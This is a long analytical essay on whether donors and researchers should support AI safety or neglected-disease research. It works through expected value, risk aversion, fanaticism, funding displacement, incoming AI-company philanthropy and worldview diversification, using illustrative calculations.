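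Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If two independent estimates put the AI project at 1,000 times the prior, the adjusted figure in the first row rises from 2.0 to 3.5, slightly above the disease project's. Four such estimates would raise it to 8.4. But published estimates for AI safety often share inputs, such as the superforecasters' probabilities or the guess that doubling the research removes 5% of the risk, so two of them may provide little more evidence than one.

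A donor looking for the best project has another reason to distrust a high estimate. Unbiased estimates are right on average, but the project at the top of a list is usually there partly because its error was favourable. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains that someone who always picks the highest estimate will therefore usually be disappointed. If a donor compares ten equally good projects, the winner will typically look about six times better than it is when the error is 0.5 on the log10 scale, and about 200 times better when the error is 1.5.

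### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Karnofsky also used the adjustment to answer a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $5 and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people unless he gets it. However unlikely the threat is, he can name a number so large that paying him has the higher expected value.

Suppose the prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The stranger's claim implies that paying is worth X, and the error in that figure is also X. The adjusted value is then

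X ÷ (X² + 1)

which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100. Bigger threats therefore deserve less attention. This result depends on two assumptions: that the error grows as fast as the claim, and that the prior is a bell curve. Ord rejected the bell curve for cases like this one.

Some philosophers defend fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of enough good can outweigh a certain benefit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who could buy bed nets and be certain of saving one life. The donor could instead fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future, with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and the same would be true for a large enough finite number of lives.

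Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is absurd but doubts that such intuitions are reliable. He cites studies in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications. If a donor rejects it but always ranks two gambles the same way when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number, the donor must sometimes prefer a minuscule benefit to an astronomically large one because the minuscule benefit is very slightly more probable.

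Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a similar problem through a series of trades. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades on the same terms. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

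There are three ways out, and each has a cost:

- Someone can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. A reckless person also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite benefit.
- Someone can refuse a trade at some point, which they call timid. The refusal means giving up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Someone can say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

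Another odd consequence of timid views is that a donor might need to know how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt to decide whether a gamble is worthwhile. If extra happy lives add less and less value as the total rises towards a ceiling, the value of the gamble depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. Wilkinson later defended a version of this objection against its critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a range of attitudes to extreme risks is rationally permissible, but that the most thorough versions of fanaticism and its opposite are not.

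### Whether AI safety depends on fanaticism

On the estimates that most donors use, the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.38% and about 9%, but a single donor has only a tiny effect on it. In the earlier example, where AI safety saves a life for $350, donating $1 million lowers the risk of extinction by 3.6 in ten million.

Donors to disease research also rely on small chances. In Giving What We Can's example of a programme that needs $800 million, a gift of $1,000 has a 1 in 800,000 chance of completing the budget. A gift of $1 million has a 1 in 800 chance, which is still about 3,500 times the chance that the same sum prevents extinction.

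A donor might decide to ignore any chance below one in a million. This would rule out giving $1 million to AI safety, but the rule has strange results when many donors follow it. If 10,000 people each planned to give $1 million, they could double the $10 billion of world spending assumed in the example. That would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point and save 20 million expected lives. Yet each donor would keep the money because one gift's chance of helping is below the cutoff. The rule would also stop small donors from funding the disease programme.

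Fanaticism matters more if most of the value comes from the far future. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future people. Even if a donor gives that future a one-in-a-trillion chance, it contributes a trillion expected lives, 125 times the present population of 8 billion. A donor who refuses to act on such a small chance can still support AI safety for the sake of people alive today, but then has to compare its cost per life with that of disease research.

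Calculations about the far future are also unstable. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future in its cross-cause model, the average value of reducing existential risk swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulations to the next. It stabilized only after billions of simulations. The model also treats its inputs as independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads fastest through space, the expected value could become hugely negative.

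### How attitudes to risk change the ranking

Duffy opens Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value (12 lives compared with 9.9), but many people would take the safer one. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on this work, Clatterbuck (2024) distinguishes three attitudes that might explain this preference. People may want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, avoid wasting their own effort, or avoid bets whose probabilities they do not know.

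Before allowing for risk, Duffy had found bed nets about as cost-effective as projects that make small cuts in existential risk, while projects that make much larger cuts were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective. Clatterbuck reports that aversion to the worst outcomes tends to favour work on existential risk even more than expected value does. Aversion to making no difference and aversion to unknown probabilities both favour global health, and under either one, the more speculative existential risk projects quickly came out worse than doing nothing.

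A simple calculation shows why donors who fear a bad outcome and donors who fear making no difference would choose differently. One way to model risk aversion is to weight a good result by less than its probability, for example by the probability squared. For a donor worried about making no difference, the probability to square is the chance that the gift itself succeeds. The table applies this to $1 million, using the examples above and treating the bed nets as certain to work.

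| Use of $1 million | Chance that the gift succeeds | DALYs averted if it does | Expected DALYs averted | DALYs after squaring the chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bed nets | Certain | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| $800 million disease programme | 1 in 800 | 80 million | 100,000 | 125 |
| AI safety | 1 in 2.8 million | 320 billion | 115,000 | 0.04 |

The disease programme and AI safety have similar expected values. But if the donor squares the chance of success, both score far lower than bed nets, with AI safety much lower than the disease programme.

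A donor who worries about the worst outcome for the world instead squares humanity's chance of survival. If the risk of extinction is 5%, the squared chance of survival is 0.95², or 0.9025. Raising the chance by 3.6 in ten million raises its square by about 6.8 in ten million, so AI safety is worth 1.9 times its expected value. The value of bed nets hardly changes. The donor's effect is equally small in both calculations, but in this one it reduces a risk that is already large enough to worry about.

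Squaring is only an illustration, and Duffy also tried weaker and stronger degrees of aversion. Clatterbuck warns that someone who wants most to avoid the worst outcomes should consider carefully whether a project might backfire. Extinction may not be the worst outcome, since people could survive for a very long time under a cruel AI dictatorship.

Aversion to unknown probabilities is a separate reason to prefer health. In one Rethink Priorities model, the future was worth 110 million times more if humanity soon becomes safe and grows rapidly than if risk and population stay constant. Clatterbuck became more averse to bets with unknown probabilities during the project, because the results depended on whether a chance was one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, and she had no information to tell which. But she became less sympathetic to the wish to make a difference oneself.

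Some projects do fairly well under all three attitudes. Protective equipment against pandemics is unlikely to backfire and saves lives even if no extreme pandemic comes. Technology for developing mRNA vaccines quickly has similar benefits, though it might also help someone engineer a virus. Within AI, Clatterbuck tentatively rates governance and testing as safer than a pause in development, which could let less careful developers catch up. Campaigns for farmed animals were the most consistent winner in the comparison, ahead of both global health and existential risk. Rethink Priorities found no argument that decisively favours one way of handling risk, so it uses several.

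### When the long-run effects are unknown

A risk-averse donor still has to judge roughly how likely an action is to do good. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves questioned whether donors can do this. Even a trivial act, such as helping someone across a road, changes the timing of other events and eventually which people are born. Greaves thinks a donor can ignore such effects if there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad, since the possible good and bad effects cancel out.

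Cases are harder when there are real reasons on both sides. Saving children from malaria may increase the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population may produce more ideas and faster growth, or put more pressure on land and public services. Faster growth may make countries more stable, or bring dangerous technology sooner. These reasons do not obviously balance, and the total effect over centuries could be much larger than the benefit to the children.

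Suppose a donor thinks the later effects of saving one life could be worth anything from −3 to +3 lives. Including the life itself, the total value of saving one life is between −2 and +4. A drug that saves 400 lives is better than one that saves 200 if that total is positive, but worse if it is negative. More precise trials of the drugs would not settle whether it is positive or negative.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers a donor whose evidence supports a range of probabilities and gives no reason to pick one of them. Funding bed nets may be better than funding an ordinary charity on some of these probabilities and worse on others. Under one plausible rule, the donor may choose any option that no alternative beats across the whole range, so the donor might not be rationally required to give to the charity that saves more lives.

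The long-run effects of AI safety work are also uncertain, even though its supporters, unlike those of a malaria drug, can say they are aiming directly at a lasting effect, the survival of humanity. Safety research may speed up AI, a policy may give power to the wrong government, and the future this work preserves may contain more suffering than happiness. A donor can avoid these doubts by choosing disease research only if they give little weight to that research's own distant effects.

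Donors who count only people now alive avoid most of the problem, as do those who heavily discount later benefits. Donors can also apply Karnofsky's adjustment to time. Clatterbuck mentions work by her colleagues that starts from a prior that present actions have no effect on the far future, and allows for our knowing less about effects further in the future. Estimates for the next few decades then keep much of their weight, while those for a million years from now shrink towards zero. A donor who accepts this prior can still compare nearer effects, but gives up much of the longtermist case for AI safety.

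## What would happen without the extra money or the extra researcher

The formula for the value of an extra dollar assumes that other funders do not react to it. Cotton-Barratt expected this to hold in the very short term. Over the next few years, a gift might attract other donors by showing that a field is worth supporting. Later it might deter them by using up some of the best opportunities.

A gift that replaces someone else's money still does some good, because the other donor can now pay for something else. Suppose a project does v units of good per dollar, other donors would have supplied a share d of the gift anyway, and their next choice does w units per dollar. Each dollar of the gift is then worth

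(1 − d)v + dw

If a foundation would have paid for an entire malaria drug trial and its next choice is 80% as good, a donor who pays for it first achieves 80% of what the trial achieves. GiveWell's estimate for malaria medicine in Nigeria included this kind of adjustment.

If each dollar of a gift instead attracts m dollars from others, it is worth v + m(v − w), where v is the good a dollar does here and w is the good an attracted dollar would have done elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives an example. Many of its grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, so a dollar from someone else lets them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures' next choice is 80% as good, the outside dollar is worth 1.2 times its direct effect, rather than twice.

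When US aid money for malaria vaccines ended in 2025, other donors replaced it unevenly. According to GHTC, the coalition that mapped research disrupted by the cuts, Oxford found other funding for a planned early trial, after a delay. At PATH, work on an improved vaccine largely stopped and several researchers lost their jobs. The US Army's Walter Reed institute found enough internal money to finish manufacturing its candidate vaccine, but GHTC reports no clear way to get it into human trials. GHTC campaigns for research funding and chose which cases to include, so the cases don't show how often replacement money arrives.

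### Depending on one or two donors

The Gates Foundation dominates philanthropy for neglected disease research, and Coefficient Giving dominates it for AI safety, so the effect of a smaller gift in either field depends heavily on what the large funder would have done without it. In Radio Generation's *Philanthropy drives push for affordable vaccines targeting neglected diseases*, the head of the International Vaccine Institute calls Gates money central to work on diseases that drug companies ignore. If the foundation would pay for a vaccine trial anyway, a smaller donor should look for a project it has turned down.

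Unrestricted money can also add more than its size suggests. In *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* (Patton, 2025), DNDi's head of fundraising says that donors now tie most of DNDi's funding to particular projects. Some projects wait for a suitable grant, and DNDi finds it harder to develop several compounds in parallel. One exception was €39 million from Sanofi, which had received a US voucher for faster review of another drug when it registered fexinidazole. DNDi could spend that money freely and used some of it to start work on medicines for severe dengue. Brazil's government, by contrast, has given $1.5 million specifically for research on a disease common in Brazil.

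In AI safety, Coefficient Giving argues that outside donors can fund work that it cannot:

- Good Ventures declines some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, including some conservative groups working on AI policy.
- Policy groups gain influence from funders who fit their setting. A European group benefits from European donors, and a right-of-centre group from right-of-centre ones.
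- Independent funders can correct Coefficient's mistakes. It was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and another fund was already supporting some of that work.

Coefficient claims that it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. Its staff have seen many proposals, but they are also trying to recruit donors, and they do not publish the calculation. The claim also compares AI safety grants only with other AI safety grants. A donor who thinks the marginal grant saves a life for $10,000 would expect the recommended grants to save one for $2,000 to $5,000, which would match or beat bed nets. If the donor's starting estimate is $50,000, even a fivefold improvement would only bring it down to $10,000 per life, which is worse than bed nets.

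AI safety funding is also unusually dependent on the industry it studies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in AI share prices would reduce the money for checking AI systems, because future donors' wealth consists largely of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. The systems would be just as dangerous. Disease research depends more on government budgets, which can also fall suddenly.

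### The expected money from AI companies

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees held roughly $370 billion for philanthropy. According to TNW, a 10% annual payout would give about $37 billion a year. Ransohoff thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if company valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Those sums cover every cause the donors might choose.

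Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

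How fast the donors give matters as much as how rich they are. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, accepts about $400 billion in assets and a 10% payout as reasonable guesses, but expects a very wide range of outcomes. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, replies that the wealthy have kept giving about 1% to 1.5% a year through earlier waves of new fortunes.

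| Share given each year | Yearly giving from $400 billion |
| --- | --- |
| 1% to 1.5%, the historical rate Reich cites | $4 billion to $6 billion |
| 5%, the usual minimum for private foundations | $20 billion |
| 10%, Ransohoff's assumption | $40 billion |

Reich worries that advisers will steer new donors into donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Berger thinks these funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepts that the average is high, but notes that some donors leave money there for a lifetime.

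*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how much philanthropic funding will reach AI safety, narrowly defined. In the base case, yearly funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. The field can use only $0.92 billion in 2028, and about $20 billion accumulates unspent before its capacity catches up with funding in 2033. PierreChuzeville presents this as a scenario whose assumptions readers should challenge.

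Some of them already look wrong. The model starts from $0.22 billion of funding in 2025, less than Coefficient alone committed that year. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One funder is thus committing more in 2026 than the model says the whole field can use in 2028. (Commitments can take years to spend, so the field may still be absorbing money more slowly than these totals imply.)

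More money would also lower the value of each AI safety dollar given today. In the earlier example, safety work saved a life for $350 if the world spent $10 billion before the danger arrived. Spending $6.84 billion a year from 2028 to 2035 would bring the total to about $55 billion and raise the cost to about $1,900 per life. That is still cheaper than bed nets, but someone who started with a less favourable estimate of safety work could end up preferring the nets.

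Health will receive some of the same wealth. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion across health and AI resilience, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient Giving, but its first health programme is for Alzheimer's disease, so neglected diseases may receive little even from a large health budget. Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expects much more money for such work in future. If that money pays for the cheapest bed nets and malaria medicine, the benchmark for both causes will become more expensive.

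### Whether the AI safety field can absorb it

Coefficient's staff think their own time limits their grants more than money does. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. With one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually stay unspent for another year. Another appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, attributes the bottleneck to a shortage of founders, because funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done.

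The writer Scott Alexander doubted this in a reply to the recruitment post, naming five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and asked why Coefficient needs so many specialists if that works.

The reply from Coefficient's side gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might be looking for other donors, its next project might fall below Coefficient's standard, or nobody might have had time to reassess it. Coefficient's new staff would also spend much of their time designing projects and finding people to run them, which takes longer than judging applications. Alexander and Coefficient can both be right, because existing groups may be able to use tens of millions of dollars more while nobody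 has a good plan for spending billions.

Some recent grants show that funding for AI safety can expand quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. It also approved, 12 days after the first conversation, $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. It is too early to know what the research will achieve.

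Fortune (2026) published an argument that America's 1.8 million non-profits, which already use about $600 billion a year, can use AI wealth without new infrastructure. Very few of them do AI safety research, so this helps disease charities and bed net programmes more than AI safety.

Berger and his colleagues conclude that donors should give sooner. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so they can use money better in two years if some of it arrives now. A donor who adds to a large pool of money that can't be spent until more staff are hired achieves little this year, and would achieve much more by finding a sound project that the big funders have had no time to examine.

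### Disease products waiting for trials

Some disease projects instead have a candidate and a team but no money. MedPath's *Dengue Vaccine Trial in Bangladesh Stalls Due to Funding Shortage* describes a vaccine that did well in phase II but could not enter a phase III trial in Bangladesh. Developers were already running phase III trials in India and Brazil, so money for the Bangladesh trial could bring the vaccine to patients there sooner but would not determine whether it was ever developed.

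The value of funding a trial depends on how long it would otherwise wait for money. Suppose a trial costs $50 million and has a 40% chance of producing a drug that averts 500,000 DALYs a year. If another donor would pay for it two years later, funding it now averts an expected 2 × 0.4 × 500,000 = 400,000 DALYs at $125 each, which is more expensive than bed nets. If nobody else would pay for ten years, the cost falls to $25 per DALY, much cheaper than bed nets.

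Money cannot remove every delay. *Accelerating vaccine research and development for skin neglected tropical diseases* explains that researchers lack a reliable measurement, such as a blood test, that would show whether a vaccine protects people against leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies. Without one, they struggle to decide how many people a trial needs. Leprosy can take up to 20 years to produce symptoms, and scientists cannot easily grow the bacteria that cause it in a laboratory.

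### If AI speeds up disease research

An extra dollar brings a discovery forward by 1/R years, where R is the yearly research effort, in dollars, when the discovery comes. If AI has multiplied that effort tenfold by then, a dollar given today moves the date only a tenth as far, and the malaria estimate of $110 per DALY becomes $1,100. A donor who is unsure whether this will happen can average the two cases.

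| Chance that a tenfold speed-up comes before the discovery | Cost per DALY |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $110 |
| 10% | $120 |
| 50% | $200 |
| 90% | $580 |
| 100% | $1,100 |

AI forecasts differ enough to put donors at opposite ends of this table. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI to take over all AI research within a year or two, and thousands of other jobs soon afterwards. The head of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years but is uncertain, and considers most of the team's work worthwhile even if it arrives much later.

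The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. If AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. DNDi estimates that developing a completely new treatment takes 10 to 15 years, so one begun now would probably reach patients before 2050 but not before the dates the company employees expect.

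New medicines could still arrive slowly even if the fast forecasts of AI progress are right. If a drug needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials, approval and delivery, a tenfold speed-up in discovery cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, which makes the whole process about 1.4 times as fast. Money for trials would keep most of its value, and might become more valuable if AI produces more good candidates than anyone can afford to test.

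In *Public Data for Health*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) note that AI has started to solve mathematical problems whose answers people can check without new data, but they expect many medical breakthroughs to need new observations as well as better models. They also note that 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials. The foundation is supporting more than $125 million in grants for scientific data, including a project to train AI models to predict how the body absorbs a drug, which could prevent some of these failures. Such data may also become more useful if AI improves quickly, unlike laboratory work that AI could soon repeat.

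Some trials may get faster. Researchers can now use sandflies to infect volunteers with skin leishmaniasis under controlled conditions, so a phase I trial can give early signs of whether a vaccine works. No similar method would shorten a trial in which researchers have to wait years for leprosy to appear.

Products already in human trials have a head start on anything AI designs later. GHTC's *Neglected tropical diseases* lists phase II vaccine candidates for schistosomiasis and hookworm, and promising phase II results for fosravuconazole, a weekly treatment for the fungal form of mycetoma. If a hookworm vaccine arrived in 2032 and AI produced a much better one in 2040, the first would protect people for eight years in the meantime. If the better one came in 2034, the first would be needed for only two years. Fast AI progress is therefore a reason to move money from early drug discovery towards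 late-stage trials and delivery, and perhaps to bed nets, which can protect people this year.

### If AI does the safety research

The same discount applies to AI safety work. Coefficient Giving reports that new models already help researchers improve security and check mathematically that software does what its designers intended. Suppose the world spends $10 billion on safety before the danger arrives, and AI makes the last $3 billion ten times as productive. The total is then equivalent to $37 billion at today's productivity. A dollar spent now buys a smaller share of that total, so the cost per life saved in the earlier example rises from $350 to about $1,300.

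The discount gives donors a reason to save some money and pay for AI labour later. But if they wait, the useful period may be very short, or no organisation may be ready to direct the work. Early research can also teach people how to check what AI systems produce, which they need to know before they can rely on AI to do safety research.

Fast AI progress also affects the two fields differently. If AI finds a malaria vaccine in 2032, malaria research funded in 2026 may have added little, but children will still get the vaccine. If dangerous AI arrives that year, safety work will have less time to succeed. Faster progress therefore lowers the value of disease research, while its effect on the value of safety work depends on whether present work can still change the outcome. Coefficient set up a team in 2025 to plan for AI that transforms society within a few years, while its other teams prepare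 for a range of dates.

### How a parasitologist and an engineer might choose

A person's contribution also depends on what would happen without them. A simple estimate is

net years = years worked × (own output − chance someone else fills the post × that person's output)

with output measured against an average researcher in the field. The table uses invented figures for the next ten years and assumes that a replacement would be average.

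| Choice | Years of retraining | Own output | Chance someone else fills the post | Net years of average work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parasitologist stays in disease research | 0 | 1.5 | 60% | 9.0 |
| Parasitologist moves to technical AI safety | 2 | 0.7 | 60% | 0.8 |
| The same move, into a post that is hard to fill | 2 | 0.7 | 10% | 4.8 |
| Machine-learning engineer moves to AI safety | 0.5 | 1.2 | 60% | 5.7 |
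| Engineer retrains as a parasitologist | 4 | 0.6 | 60% | 0 |

For the parasitologist, moving to an easily filled post makes sense only if an average year of AI safety work does more than 11 times as much good as an average year of disease research. For a hard-to-fill post, the ratio falls to about 1.9. The engineer who retrains adds nothing, because the person who would otherwise have had the job is likely to be better at it. The formula doesn't include what that person does instead, so if they take another useful job in the same field, the loss from displacing them is smaller than the table shows.

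Retraining matters more when time is short. If only four years of work count, two years of study use up half of them. Moving the parasitologist into the hard-to-fill post would then be worthwhile only if AI safety work were at least three times as valuable per year as disease research, up from 1.9 times. But staying would also be less valuable if AI soon made disease research much faster.

Replaceability varies a lot within AI safety. Coefficient's recruiters report that when a strong candidate turns down a job, they often hire nobody instead. Alexander complained that some organisations appeal for people and then reject thousands of clever applicants. The response was that Coefficient does hire recent graduates, but needs experienced managers before it can take on many more. Another commenter pointed out that the graduates mentioned in the response had all attended Harvard or Oxford. An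 engineer who has led a research team may therefore be much harder to replace than a student applying for a first job.

Training programmes are a less drastic way to test fit than resigning. BlueDot's online courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. That figure does not show how many would have done so anyway. How easily the parasitologist could return to the old field also matters. Vaccine researchers left unemployed by the American cuts might quickly fill an ordinary vacancy, but nobody could quickly replace someone who has spent ten years on one parasite.

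A researcher can change cause without changing skills. The parasitologist could test whether AI models help people make dangerous pathogens, or join a biosecurity group. Coefficient Giving committed more than $150 million to biosecurity in the first part of 2026, up from $30 million in all of 2024. The engineer could build models that predict which drug candidates will fail. An engineer who cares most about malaria but doesn't want to learn biology could also keep a well-paid job and help fund a stalled trial, since many disease projects need money more than they need engineers.

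## Choosing one cause or dividing between them

A donor who has compared the two fields will usually think the next dollar does more good in one of them. A small gift should go entirely to that field. A very large gift can fund so much of the field's work that further dollars would do no more good there than in the other, and then it makes sense to divide the gift.

### When a gift is large enough to divide

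Suppose disease research receives D dollars a year and AI safety receives S. If returns are logarithmic, the good done by both fields together is

a ln D + b ln S

where a and b are the weights the donor gives to the fields, in proportion to the good that doubling each budget would do. The next dollar does a/D of good in disease research and b/S in AI safety. While one of these is larger, moving a dollar towards it helps. The best split makes them equal, which happens when

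D/S = a/b

Total spending in the two fields should therefore be proportional to the weights. These totals include everyone else's money, so the donor's own gift may still belong entirely in one field.

Suppose disease research has a budget of $4 billion and AI safety has $2 billion. (The second figure is a guess, because nobody knows what companies and governments spend on AI safety.) If a donor thinks that doubling either budget would do the same amount of good, the first dollar does twice as much good in AI safety. AI safety keeps an advantage until it has gained $2 billion, when the two budgets are equal. After that, the donor should divide each further dollar equally between them. The table measures the benefit in doublings of either budget.

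| Gift | Best use | Benefit of the best use | All to AI safety | Half to each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | All to AI safety | 0.00072 | 0.00072 | 0.00054 |
| $2 billion | All to AI safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| $3 billion | $2.5 billion to AI safety, $0.5 billion to disease research | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| $10 billion | $6 billion to AI safety, $4 billion to disease research | 3.00 | 2.58 | 2.98 |

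The donor with $1 million loses a quarter of the possible benefit by giving half to each cause. With $10 billion, an equal split loses almost none of the possible benefit, while giving it all to AI safety loses 14%.

A small donor's best choice depends on how much good doubling each budget would do. If doubling disease research does twice as much good as doubling AI safety, the two budgets are already in balance and a small donor can choose either. If it does three times as much good, all of the $1 million should go to disease research. If doubling AI safety does three times as much good as doubling disease research, the first $10 billion should go to AI safety.

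Uncertainty about the facts does not change this for a donor who maximises expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that doubling AI safety does four times as much good as doubling disease research, and a 50% chance that it does none. On average it does twice as much, so on these budgets the $1 million still goes to AI safety. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) explains why the usual advice to investors doesn't carry over. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but a donor whose grants fail suffers no special penalty beyond the good not done. (A donor who particularly dislikes making no difference may still want to divide.)

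### Uncertainty about values

Averaging is harder when the donor is unsure which lives count. Suppose a donor is 70% confident that only people alive today matter and 30% confident that future people matter just as much. Also suppose that malaria research does twice as much good per dollar as AI safety on the first view, while AI safety does 1,000 times as much as malaria research on the second.

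If both views place the same value on saving a person alive today, the donor can average their scores, weighting each view by how likely it is to be right. If malaria research scores 1 on each view, AI safety scores about 300 on average, so the donor gives everything to AI safety despite thinking that the view favouring it is probably wrong. AI safety would still score higher than malaria research if that view had only a 1% chance of being right.

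Many people find this unacceptable, and some doubt that the two views have a common unit. The donor could instead act on the more likely view and give everything to malaria research, or divide the money 70:30. Dividing it this way gives even someone with $1,000 a reason to fund both causes, but it ignores how much is at stake on each view.

### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky, writing about Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs combine opinions about facts, values and how to handle uncertainty. Worldview diversification means putting substantial, though not necessarily equal, amounts of money behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible.

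He began with the case against dividing money between worldviews, using farm animals as an example. At the time, $100 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saved about a year of human life. If a year of a hen's life counted as much as a year of a human's, the same money spent on campaigns against cages did 10,000 times as much good. If the human year counted 100 times as much, the campaigns would still be 100 times better, and if hens didn't matter at all, the campaigns would be worthless. The two would be about equal only if the value of a hen's year fell within a narrow range. A funder might conclude that one worldview must be far better than the others and spend everything on its best guess about which.

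Karnofsky's reply depends on real doubt about which worldview is best and on sharply diminishing returns within each. He guessed that a funder already giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as AI safety would accomplish only about twice as much by giving ten times as much. At that rate, if one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, spending a tenth of the budget on each yields 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best one yields 5 × 2 = 10.

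The argument is weaker with only two causes. If returns follow a smooth curve that fits Karnofsky's guess, doubling a cause's funding increases the good it does by 23%. An equal split then beats giving everything to the better cause only if that cause is less than about 4.3 times as good as the other. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, but he considered the plausible worldviews roughly comparable once he allowed for possible mistakes in his whole method of estimating value.

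He also asked what people with different values would agree to before knowing which of them would be rich. Even without a common unit of value, they might agree that anyone who ended up with a very large fortune should put some of it into each person's favourite cause. If the guess about returns is right, a rich person who kept only a tenth for their own cause would still achieve half as much for it as by giving it everything, and the others would gain a great deal.

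Working in several causes also helps a foundation learn. Its staff build expertise that it will need if it changes its mind, and they can apply lessons from one field to another. The foundation also gets a fairer test of its judgement. If each grant programme has a 20% chance of a clear success, a foundation with one programme will probably have no clear successes, while one with ten independent programmes has an 89% chance of at least one.

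Health work gives faster feedback than AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organisation's grants to proven health programmes have saved over 100,000 lives and that it supported late trials of R21, a malaria vaccine now in use. For AI safety, his evidence is the growth of organisations such as MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers, which had five fellows in its first cohort and now takes around 100 in each.

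Few of these reasons apply to an ordinary donor, who has no staff and cannot exhaust a cause's best opportunities. Karnofsky thought worldview diversification made no sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

### Cooperation between donors who disagree

Small donors can still gain by coordinating with people who have other priorities. Suppose two donors have $1 million each. The first thinks the money would do 10 units of good in AI safety, 8 in pandemic vaccines and 1 in malaria research. The second thinks it would do 10 in malaria research, 8 in pandemic vaccines and 1 in AI safety. If each funds their own favourite, the total is 11 units by either donor's estimates, but if both fund pandemic vaccines, it is 16.

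The agreement depends on trust, because a donor who quietly funds a favourite while the other keeps to the agreement would value the result at 18. It also requires a project that both donors rate highly. Without one, they do best by funding separate causes.

### What fixed shares give up

A hypothetical foundation always gives half of its $100 million budget to health and half to AI safety. Its staff estimate that the last health grant saves a life for every $6,000 and the last AI safety grant saves one for every $2,000. By these estimates, moving $6 million from health to AI safety would save 3,000 lives instead of 1,000, so keeping the split fixed means saving 2,000 fewer lives in expectation.

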